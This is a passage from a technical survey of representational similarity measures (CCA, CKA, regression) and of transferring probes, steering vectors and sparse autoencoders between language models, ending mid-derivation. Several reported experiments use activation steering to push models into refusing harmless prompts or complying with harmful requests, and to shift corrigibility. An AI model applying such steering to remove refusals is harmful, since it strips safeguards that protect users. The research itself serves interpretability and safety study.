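In the quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps, C_XY = [[0, 2], [−1, 0]], and whitening turns it into [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. Both singular values are 1, so the CCA score is 1, even though the target doubles one of the source's coordinates.

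Whitening gives each network's activations equal variance in every direction, so the CCA score doesn't change if we multiply either network's activations by an invertible matrix or shift them by a constant. The score is 1 whenever an invertible linear map relates the two spaces exactly.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

A plain average weights every canonical correlation equally, including those for directions that hardly vary. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argue in *SVCCA* that many of these directions are noise. Their method first reduces each network to the principal components that explain 99% of its variance, then applies CCA to those components. In a 512-unit layer of an image classifier, keeping 25 of the resulting directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the full layer.

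Rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling don't change the SVCCA score. Stretching can change it, because it affects which components survive the 99% cut.

That cut is risky for language models with massive activations. In the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, one component holds over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA would keep only that component and discard everything else the layer represents.

Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but weights their correlations. Let hᵢ be the ith weighted sum of source coordinates, listed over the inputs and scaled to length one. Its weight is

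αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

where xⱼ is the source's jth column, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. In the quarter-turn example they are 2/3 and 1/3.

PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come from only one of the networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotating that network's activations can also change the score, because each weight is a sum of absolute values, which depends on the choice of axes.

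Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to measure similarity within two groups of image classifiers, one trained on correct labels and the other trained to memorise random labels. Early layers were about as similar in one group as in the other. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. For centred activations, the linear version is

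CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA can also be read as a comparison of two tables. XXᵀ contains the dot products between every pair of inputs in the source, and YYᵀ contains the same for the target. CKA is the cosine similarity between these tables when each is treated as a long list of numbers. It therefore measures how closely the similarities between inputs in the source match those in the target.

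In the quarter-turn example, XᵀY has entries 8 and −4, so the numerator is 64 + 16 = 80. The denominator is √68 · √128 = 93.3, so CKA is 0.86. CKA is below 1 because inputs 3 and 4 are half as far apart as inputs 1 and 2 in the source, while both pairs are equally far apart in the target.

CKA stays the same when activations are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but changes when one axis is stretched. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage because they regard the relative sizes of directions as part of what a network has learned. Their reasons are that gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to have similar large principal components.

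"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their starting weights, measuring how often each score correctly matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best version of CCA 15.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. CKA's large lead may therefore be specific to convolutional networks.

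If CKA is exactly 1, the two tables are proportional, and a rotation with a single scale factor relates the activations on those inputs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) similarly derives a linear map from equal similarity structure. An exact linear map doesn't guarantee a CKA of 1, since the map in the example is exact and CKA is only 0.86.

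### How the scores relate to regression

CCA, CKA and R² all summarise the same correlations with different weights. Let oᵢⱼ be the squared correlation between the source's ith principal component and the target's jth. Let aᵢ and cⱼ be the eigenvalues of XᵀX and YᵀY, which measure how much those components vary. Rewriting Kornblith and colleagues' formulas for a map from source to target gives

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / (width of the narrower network)

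R² = Σᵢⱼ cⱼoᵢⱼ / Σⱼ cⱼ

CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢcⱼoᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² · √Σⱼ cⱼ²)

where R² is for least squares on the fitting data. CCA uses no variance weights, R² uses the target's, and CKA uses both networks'. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, it counts ten times as much in R² and a hundred times as much in CKA. A few massive activations can therefore dominate CKA even more than they dominate R².

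Swapping source and target leaves CCA and CKA unchanged but can change R². The example shows this if we change the target's first coordinate to (√2, √2, −√2, −√2) over the four inputs. The new coordinate has the same variance as the old one but is uncorrelated with both source coordinates.

| Score | Original example | First target coordinate replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA, weighted by the source | 1 | 0.67 |
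| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| R², source to target | 1 | 0.5 |
| R², target to source | 1 | 0.8 |

The source now predicts half of the target's variance, while the target predicts 80% of the source's because the source coordinate it can still predict has the larger variance.

A CKA value doesn't determine how well a map can fit. Suppose two networks share a coordinate with variance 1, and each also has a coordinate with variance 0.4 that is unrelated to anything in the other. Their CKA is 1/(1 + 0.4²) = 0.86, the same as in the original example, but the best linear map has an R² of 0.71 instead of 1.

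### Scores on random data

With too few inputs, CCA gives a perfect score even to unrelated networks, for the same reason that a linear map can fit random activations exactly. If one network's activations on n inputs have n − 1 independent columns after centring, weighted sums of those columns can reproduce every centred column of the other network, so all the canonical correlations are 1.

No other formula can fix this and keep CCA's invariance. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every network whose activations have rank n, so it can't distinguish their activations from noise.

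CCA can find high correlations between unrelated activations even when there are more inputs than dimensions. As with R² on pure noise, chance alone gives a mean squared canonical correlation of about p/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p is the width of the wider network. For 5,400 inputs and the widths of Llama-3.2-1B (2,048) and Gemma-2-9B (3,584), this is about 0.66. The two widths add up to 233 more than n − 1, so at least 233 of the canonical correlations are exactly 1.

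CKA has a similar but smaller problem. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for its value on two unrelated random matrices with widths p and q:

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/p)(1 + (n + 1)/q))

For the same two widths, chance would give:

| Inputs | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA |
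|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5,400 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

These CKA figures apply to independent coordinates with equal variance. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, which lowers the chance level for CKA. The chance level for CCA doesn't fall, because whitening gives the weak directions the same variance as the strong ones.

CKA's bias comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, and in high dimensions they are much larger than the off-diagonal entries, so the two matrices look alike even when the dot products between different inputs are unrelated across the two networks. Debiased CKA corrects for this, so it averages about zero on unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

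Murphy and colleagues showed how much debiasing CKA matters by comparing image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. For magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, ordinary CKA was the same whether or not they shuffled the recordings among the images, and debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. For functional MRI, debiased CKA was slightly positive with the correct pairing and zero after shuffling.

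One can fit CCA's weighted sums on one set of inputs and measure their correlations on another. Reducing both networks' activations to a few dozen principal components also helps, but may discard something important.

### What a score leaves out

Someone who wants to transfer a probe needs a map, and a similarity score doesn't include one. CCA computes one along the way. If UΛVᵀ is the singular value decomposition from step 3, the least-squares map is

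W = C_X^(−1/2) · UΛVᵀ · C_Y^(1/2)

Averaging the entries of Λ discards the rest of this formula. CKA never matches the two networks' coordinates, so there is no map to recover. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that CKA also doesn't identify which features the networks share.

Neither CCA nor CKA gives a residual for a single input. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant of CKA that scores each input by comparing its similarities to all the other inputs in one network with those in the other network. This score could flag an unusual input, but it is a single number, so you can't project it onto a probe or remove it from an activation as you can with a residual.

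Scores are more useful for comparing many networks with one another. Wu and colleagues measured how well different methods separate families of vision models, using d′, the gap between average similarity within and between families in units of standard deviation. They found that least squares separated the families relatively poorly. Linear CKA had a d′ of 3.91, and soft matching had a d′ of 3.59.

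There is no general standard for deciding which score is right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, therefore test 24 similarity measures against six separate criteria, such as whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features. The choice depends on what one wants to conclude:

| Method | Changes that don't affect it | Direction | Data needed | What a high value supports |
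|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear change or shift of either network | Symmetric | Many more inputs than the wider network has dimensions | The networks share linearly readable information, including in weak directions |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift or uniform scaling of either network | Symmetric | Can use fewer inputs than dimensions if debiased | The networks agree on which inputs are similar, mainly along high-variance directions |
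| Regression (held-out R²) | Any invertible linear change of the source with least squares; rotation, shift or uniform scaling of the target | Source to target | Many more inputs than source dimensions, or a ridge penalty; separate test inputs | The source linearly predicts most of the target's variance on similar inputs |
| Procrustes (held-out fit) | Rotation or shift of either network; uniform scaling if both are normalised | Symmetric at equal widths | Often works with about as many inputs as dimensions; separate test inputs | The networks have nearly the same geometry, so a rotation is enough |
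| Stitching | Any invertible linear change or shift of the source | Source to target | Inputs for fitting, a task for testing, and access to the target's later layers | The target's later layers can use the mapped activations for that task, though a map trained on the task may succeed with unrealistic ones |

The entry for regression assumes a freshly fitted map in each case.

### The argument over whether networks converge

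In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons why such scores might rise without any convergence. Larger models are usually wider, which raises the chance level of CKA when the number of inputs stays fixed. They are also deeper, so there are more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often report the highest score over all pairs, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

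They correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold t that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is the real maximum, or zero if s is below t.

If the real maximum is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is 0.17.

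In a test on 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

Calibration barely affected mutual nearest neighbours, a local measure of the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is about 1% (10/1,023), whatever the models' widths. But a version of CKA that compares distances between nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration.

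Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart they are. Local agreement may also be more useful in practice. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), neighbour overlap was better than CKA or Procrustes similarity at predicting how well two models would work together after alignment or merging.

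The evidence against global convergence is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider the question open. The trend could disappear, for example, if the threshold comes from a pair of layers with an unusually high chance level while the real similarity is in a different pair.

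*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. The contrast between the two could therefore come from the use of distances rather than from local versus global structure.

To separate these explanations, they built a global measure that also ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then counted the links the two models' trees shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance. This overlap generally increased with model size and had a correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap.

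This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the two measures partly count the same thing.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely its length matched in the two models:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, but almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average agreement, as a share of its value without weights, was:

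| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a smaller τ lowers the weight of any mismatch. The increase with model size also weakened as the distances had to match more closely, which is more informative than the decline itself. You et al. found the same pattern between video and language models.

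### What convergence would mean for a map

In the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, capable networks have the same distances between inputs, up to a scale factor. If so, a rotation and a rescaling would be enough to map between them. A rise in uncalibrated CKA scores is poor evidence that the distances match this way.

Two networks can share neighbourhoods even when no linear map relates their activations. For example, bending a flat sheet of points into a curve can preserve every point's neighbours, but no linear map from the flat sheet can reproduce the curve. If two networks agreed only in this way, separate linear maps for small regions should outperform a single global map. Armstrong and colleagues found no such advantage between language models, though their data may have been too limited to reveal it.

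The results of You et al. suggest that a rotation would leave a residual even between capable models, since it can't correct mismatched distances. They don't rule out an exact linear map, because stretching can change both distances and neighbours. In the quarter-turn example, the least-squares map is exact even though input 3's nearest neighbour is input 4 in the source, while inputs 1 and 2 are both closer to it than input 4 is in the target.

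These convergence results also all come from pairing language models with image or video models, which may have less in common than two language models do. For a particular pair, it is more informative to fit both a rotation and a ridge map and compare their errors on new inputs. If ridge does much better, the networks probably stretch the space differently, or the correlations are too weak for a rotation, which can't shrink its predictions.

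## Carrying probes, steering vectors and learned features across the map

Carrying a probe across a fitted map requires a different formula than carrying a steering vector, because a steering vector changes an activation while a probe only reads it.

### The two transfer rules

Suppose that adding δ to a source activation x makes the source model reply more cheerfully. The map sends the original activation to xW + b and the changed one to (x + δ)W + b. Subtracting gives

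(x + δ)W + b − (xW + b) = δW

so the matching change in the target is δW. The offset b drops out because both terms contain it.

A probe w gives each source activation a score x·w. In the target we have only y, so we need a reverse map, fitted from target to source, to estimate x:

x ≈ yV + c

With w written as a column, the score becomes

xw ≈ (yV + c)w = y(Vw) + cw

The carried probe is therefore Vw. The constant cw shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUC, but anyone who reuses the source's threshold has to include it.

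For a ridge map, Vw = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹Yᵀ(Xw). We would get the same weights by running the source's probe on the fitting texts and using ridge regression to predict its scores from the target's activations. Carrying a probe across a ridge map is therefore equivalent to training a new probe to predict the old probe's scores on unlabelled text.

In the quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps, W = [[0, 1], [−2, 0]] and V = [[0, −0.5], [1, 0]]. The direction (1, 1) becomes (−2, 1) as a steering vector and (−0.5, 1) as a probe. These are about 37 degrees apart, and mixing them up changes the scores:

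| Direction and activation | Score on input 1 | Score on input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) on the source's activation | 2 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 1) on the target's activation | 2 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) on the target's activation | 2 | 4 |

The carried probe reproduces both source scores, but the carried steering vector, used as a probe, ranks the inputs in reverse order. Steering with the carried probe is also a mistake, because adding (−0.5, 1) to a target activation corresponds to adding (1, 0.25) in the source, which moves the second coordinate only a quarter as far as intended.

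The rules differ because the target doubles that coordinate, so a push along it must also double, while a probe must halve its weight there to give the same score. A rotation R stretches nothing, so the two rules coincide. Its reverse map is Rᵀ, and Rᵀw contains the same numbers as wR. In the example, the best rotation sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is 18 degrees from both the correct push and the correct probe.

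This may explain a result in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which carries steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. The map is a least-squares fit between the vectors the models use to score tokens. Each score is the dot product of a token's vector with the final activation, so a map between these vectors follows the probe rule. The carried steering vectors still behaved much like the originals in most cases, as we would expect if the spaces differ by roughly a rotation.

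Many directions are differences between two class means. If the map is linear, mapping all the labelled activations and taking the difference between the new means also gives δW. Armstrong and colleagues rescale each mapped activation to length one before averaging, so their direction can differ slightly from δW. Neither rule applies to nonlinear maps such as those of Oozeer and colleagues, which have no single matrix W.

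### Setting the strength and measuring recovery

The length of δW is a poor guide to the steering strength to use in the target model. Ridge regression shrinks it, and the best strength in one model may be wrong for another. Most studies therefore rescale δW to length one and choose the strength again in the target.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* sets the step size from the median length of the target's activations. Sadeghi and Becker instead scale the added vector to a fixed fraction of each activation's length, but the same fraction can disrupt models by very different amounts. A vector one-tenth as long as the activation disturbed Gemma-3-12B about 100 times as much as it disturbed their other two models, so they used one-hundredth for Gemma.

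To compare directions fairly, they compare their effects at the same small side effect. The side effect is how much steering changes the target's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, measured by KL divergence. They interpolate between tested strengths using the square root of the KL divergence, because for weak steering the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength.

The result then needs comparing with that of a native direction, which is a probe or steering vector built in the target itself. If a carried vector makes 40% of replies German, that is good when the native vector achieves 45% but poor when it achieves 85%. Recovery is the share of the native direction's effect that the carried one reproduces. For probes, recovery is calculated after subtracting the chance AUC of 0.5 from both scores, so a native AUC of 0.96 and a carried AUC of 0.90 give a recovery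 of 0.40/0.46, or 87%.

### Probes and steering vectors between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each. They fitted ridge maps for all six ordered pairs on 12,800 neutral texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. They used none of the concept data to fit the maps. The data for truthfulness were true and false answers to trick questions, and the data for sentiment were Yelp reviews.

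The steering vector was Δμ, the difference between the two class means. The probe was (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. The probe therefore gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The recoveries were:

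| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count a recovery of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by this rule because the steering recovery fell between those thresholds.

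The gap between probes and steering is also partly an artefact of measuring probes by AUC. The native probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and so close to the maximum of 1, a probe can lose much of its separation between the classes with little change in AUC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation in standard deviations instead, the carried probes kept only 65% to 79% of it and beat the steering vectors in 9 comparisons rather than 11.

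Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text. A better map might carry the same vectors more successfully. The twelve comparisons also aren't independent, since each model appears in eight of them.

A third concept gives the tendency more support. Sadeghi and Becker built directions for "unknown" from 4,000 factual questions by separating the questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it never answered correctly. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUC. Carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the native increase in "I don't know" replies to questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent. Here the probes did better than the steering vectors in all six pairs, even when measured by separation.

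They also swapped the two rules. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule had recoveries between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors carried out of Gemma with the probe rule had recoveries between −13% and 7%, compared with 62% to 81% with the correct rule.

The difference is especially clear in Gemma because its own Δμ steers well but is a poor probe for the concept, with an AUC of about 0.6. The steering rule maps another model's direction to something like Gemma's Δμ, so the result is also a poor probe. The probe rule preserves a direction's readout, which for Gemma's Δμ contains little information about the concept.

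Cosine similarity between the carried and native vectors would have been a misleading test of transfer. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet both achieved at least 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector.

### Concept vectors and the choice of fitting text

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, carried vectors for eleven concepts between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using least-squares maps without an offset. The carried vectors appeared to steer almost as well as native ones. In Llama2, the model's own vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 64% to 91%, as did the vectors carried from each of the other two models.

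The way they fitted these maps nearly guarantees such agreement. They used the same texts to fit the map and to compute the steering vector. They had at most about 2,000 texts, while the models are 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions wide. With fewer texts than dimensions, the fit is generally exact, so the map sends the difference between the source's class means to the difference between the target's class means, which is the native vector.

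A harder test in the same paper uses maps fitted on texts about a different concept. With these maps, the corrigibility vectors carried into Llama2 reached 74% and 84%. The drop was larger for a vector that makes models comply with harmful requests. Native vectors made 88% to 100% of replies harmful, and carried vectors made 88% to 98% harmful when the map was fitted on texts about the same concept. With maps from another concept, the range was 32% to 94%. Without steering, at most 4% of replies were harmful, so the maps work to some extent on concepts they weren't fitted on, but much less reliably than the main results suggest.

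Huang and colleagues also report that a vector from Qwen2-0.5B steered Qwen2-7B more strongly than it steered Qwen2-0.5B. They again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, so the mapped vector was probably close to one extracted directly from the larger model. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what the small model contributed.

One of the controls shows that a large steering effect isn't enough to establish that the map carried a concept across. Replacing the map with a random matrix made the models choose the intended answer about half the time for most concepts, presumably because the random vector disrupted them so much that their answers became random. In Qwen2, for a concept about siding with other AI systems, this raised the rate of intended answers from 9% to about 50%, while the native vector raised it only to 11%.

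In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by fitting their map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. They steered the larger model on 13 multiple-choice tasks, using both its own vectors and vectors carried over from the smaller model, and recorded the gap between the logits of the two answers to each question. The gaps produced with the two kinds of vector had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98.

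These correlations are hard to interpret as recovery because some questions favour one answer even without steering, so the gaps would correlate even if the carried vector did nothing. At zero steering strength, the correlation is exactly 1 for any pair of vectors. A test on refusals gives more direct evidence. Native and carried vectors had similar effects over a range of strengths, though each point averages only 15 replies.

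Bello and colleagues' formula for the carried vector also adds the map's offset, which should be left out. If every target activation in the quarter-turn example were shifted by (10, 0), the formula would give a steering vector of (8, 1) instead of the correct (−2, 1). If their code does the same, their results may understate how well the map works.

### Steering a model into another language

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) carried vectors for 20 languages between the same two sizes of Gemma-2. They set the strength by finding the average component z̄ of the target's activations along the carried direction v on text in the desired language. They then gave every activation h that component:

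h + (z̄ − h·v)v

This requires running the target on examples of the language, so the transfer still needs some of the data that a native vector would.

They counted how many replies to 163 prompts came out in the intended language. Without steering it was at most 1%. Some of the results were:

| Language | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
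| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

Vectors for languages that are common on the web transferred better. This may be because the map was fitted on mostly English text, whose activations vary little along the directions for less common languages.

The French row shows how a weak native baseline can distort recovery. The carried vector did almost eight times as well as the native one in the 9B model. But the 9B model's French vector worked well once carried to the 2B model, so its direction was probably fine. The strength may have been wrong for French in the 9B model. It is therefore worth checking that the native vector works and reporting its effect alongside the recovery.

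### Sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues also carried whole sparse autoencoders across the map. A sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates how active each of its features is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(xE + e)

x̂ = fD + d

E has one column per feature and D has one row per feature. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of E acts as a probe that detects its feature, and each row of D acts as a steering vector that writes it. Chen and colleagues therefore send the encoder through the reverse map and the decoder through the forward one:

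E′ = VE, e′ = cE + e

D′ = DW, d′ = dW + b

In one step, the new autoencoder gives the same result as mapping y back to the source, running the original autoencoder there and mapping its output forward. The offset b reappears in d′ because the autoencoder outputs a whole activation rather than a displacement.

Autoencoders transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B missed 39% to 52% of the target's variance without more training. The original autoencoders missed 11% to 21% in their own models. One limit is the source model's width. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so its features can span at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M.

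Transferred autoencoder weights work better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an autoencoder started from transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one started from random weights. This saving accounts for fitting the maps, which takes about 1% of the computation of a full training run. For autoencoders with few features, though, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

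The saving also depends on the small model's autoencoder already existing. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the larger model's autoencoder, so it wouldn't be worth training just for this purpose. Their estimates leave out the computation needed to run the language models to collect activations.

Chen and colleagues took probes that used a few autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and applied them, without retraining, to the same features transferred to Pythia-160M. The probes beat chance on most of eight classification datasets but did poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the transferred features nearly closed the performance gap, so the features still held the information even where the original probe weights no longer worked well. Ordinary probes on whole activations transferred with little loss on average.

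To find out which features transfer, they separated features that respond to a sentence's structure from those that respond to its meaning. Another model wrote five variants of each sentence, keeping the structure but changing the content. A feature counted as structural if it was active on the original and all five variants. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list should stay active when the list changes from fruit to animals, while a feature for food should not.

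The transfer score was the correlation, over many tokens, between a feature's contribution to next-token predictions before and after the move. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features made up most of those that transferred very well and most of those that hardly transferred at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. The evidence is indirect, because the sorting of features depends on how well the other model preserved each sentence's structure.

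A few features with known functions kept them when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two of these features write mostly to directions that have little effect on the output scores, and probably help regulate the model's confidence. They did the same in GPT-2 medium. Another feature, which turns off an attention head in GPT-2 small, also turned off a head in GPT-2 medium, but it activated a different head too, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

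## How the data used to fit the map decide where it holds

The language vectors in the previous section transferred worst for languages that were rare in the fitting text. Armstrong and colleagues directly tested how transfer depends on the fitting data by carrying the same directions between the same models through maps fitted on different prompts. Depending on the prompts, the transferred directions recovered anywhere from almost none to all of the native effect.

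### Eleven models and three tests

The experiments used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. Each activation came from the last token of a prompt and was scaled to length one. The layer was usually halfway through the model for the refusal test and three-quarters of the way through for the other tests. Every main map was a ridge regression.

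The first test induces refusals. A model's refusal direction is its average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus its average on 128 harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Llama-3.1-70B refused to name three jobs related to programming when its own direction was added. Armstrong and colleagues counted refusals on 64 other harmless prompts, using the lowest tested strength at which the target model's own direction made it refuse at least half of them.

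The other two tests use a correctness direction to answer multiple-choice questions. The direction is the average of 50 differences, one for each labelled question. Each difference is the activation on the question with its correct answer minus the average activation on the same question with its wrong answers. For a new question, the chosen answer is the candidate whose activation has the largest dot product with the direction. The test questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

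For correctness, recovery is the carried direction's gain over the target's ordinary accuracy, divided by the native direction's gain. Ordinary accuracy is how often the target's most probable answer is correct. On ARC, Gemma-2-9B scores 64% this way and 85% with its native direction, so a carried direction that scored 80% would have a recovery of 16/21, or 76%. One that scored below 64% would have a negative recovery. Models whose native direction didn't work can't serve as targets, which leaves 10 targets for refusal, 9 for ARC and all 11 for TruthfulQA.

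### Recovery with different fitting data

The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine domains that include science, law, arithmetic and programming. A second map also used unlabelled "task prompts" of the kind the direction operates on. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. For correctness, they were all the candidate answers to 200 questions from each of the two datasets. None of the task prompts were used to define or test a direction.

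| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| 600 arithmetic problems | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Control: random source direction through the general map | 0% | −149% | −3% |
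| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% |

The controls show that the effects depend on the direction. The mapped random direction is the stricter control because it passes through the same map as the real direction, so it would also produce refusals if the map turned any input into a refusal. On ARC, both controls score far below zero because using a random direction gives much worse answers than the target ordinarily does.

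The general map's 16% on ARC is uncertain (95% interval −23% to 46%), but it is clearly far below the 88% with task prompts. The general data already include 600 science questions from ARC, but without candidate answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. The fitting data therefore need to match the format of the text as well as its subject.

A few task prompts can be enough for the map to hold on a task. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the general data gave an average refusal recovery of 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. ARC needed more data, with recovery of 43% using the candidate answers to 10 questions, 65% using 25 and 88% using 200.

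When the fitting data included task prompts, refusal recovery was the same within and across model families. The two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102%, although others have reported that steering transfers poorly to models this small. Source size did matter on ARC. The two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%.

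The 102% figure slightly overstates how well the carried refusal direction works, because it comes from one steering strength per target. In a single run over the whole range of strengths, the carried direction recovered 95% of the native effect with task prompts and 67% without them.

The map probably carries the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which the target's later layers then turn into a refusal. Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the models share a mechanism, but the results for Mistral-7B suggest this narrower reading. Mistral refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own direction never made it refuse more than 20% of harmless ones, so it served only as a source. When the map was fitted with all the task prompts, the weakest run of any pair still recovered 67%, so Mistral's direction must have induced refusals in other models that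 it could not induce in Mistral.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why 32 extra prompts should matter to a map already fitted on 5,400. The map carries a source direction δ, such as the difference between two class means, to δW. Here W is the ridge solution (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, and X and Y are the centred activations on the fitting prompts.

Now assume that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise:

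y = xA + b + noise

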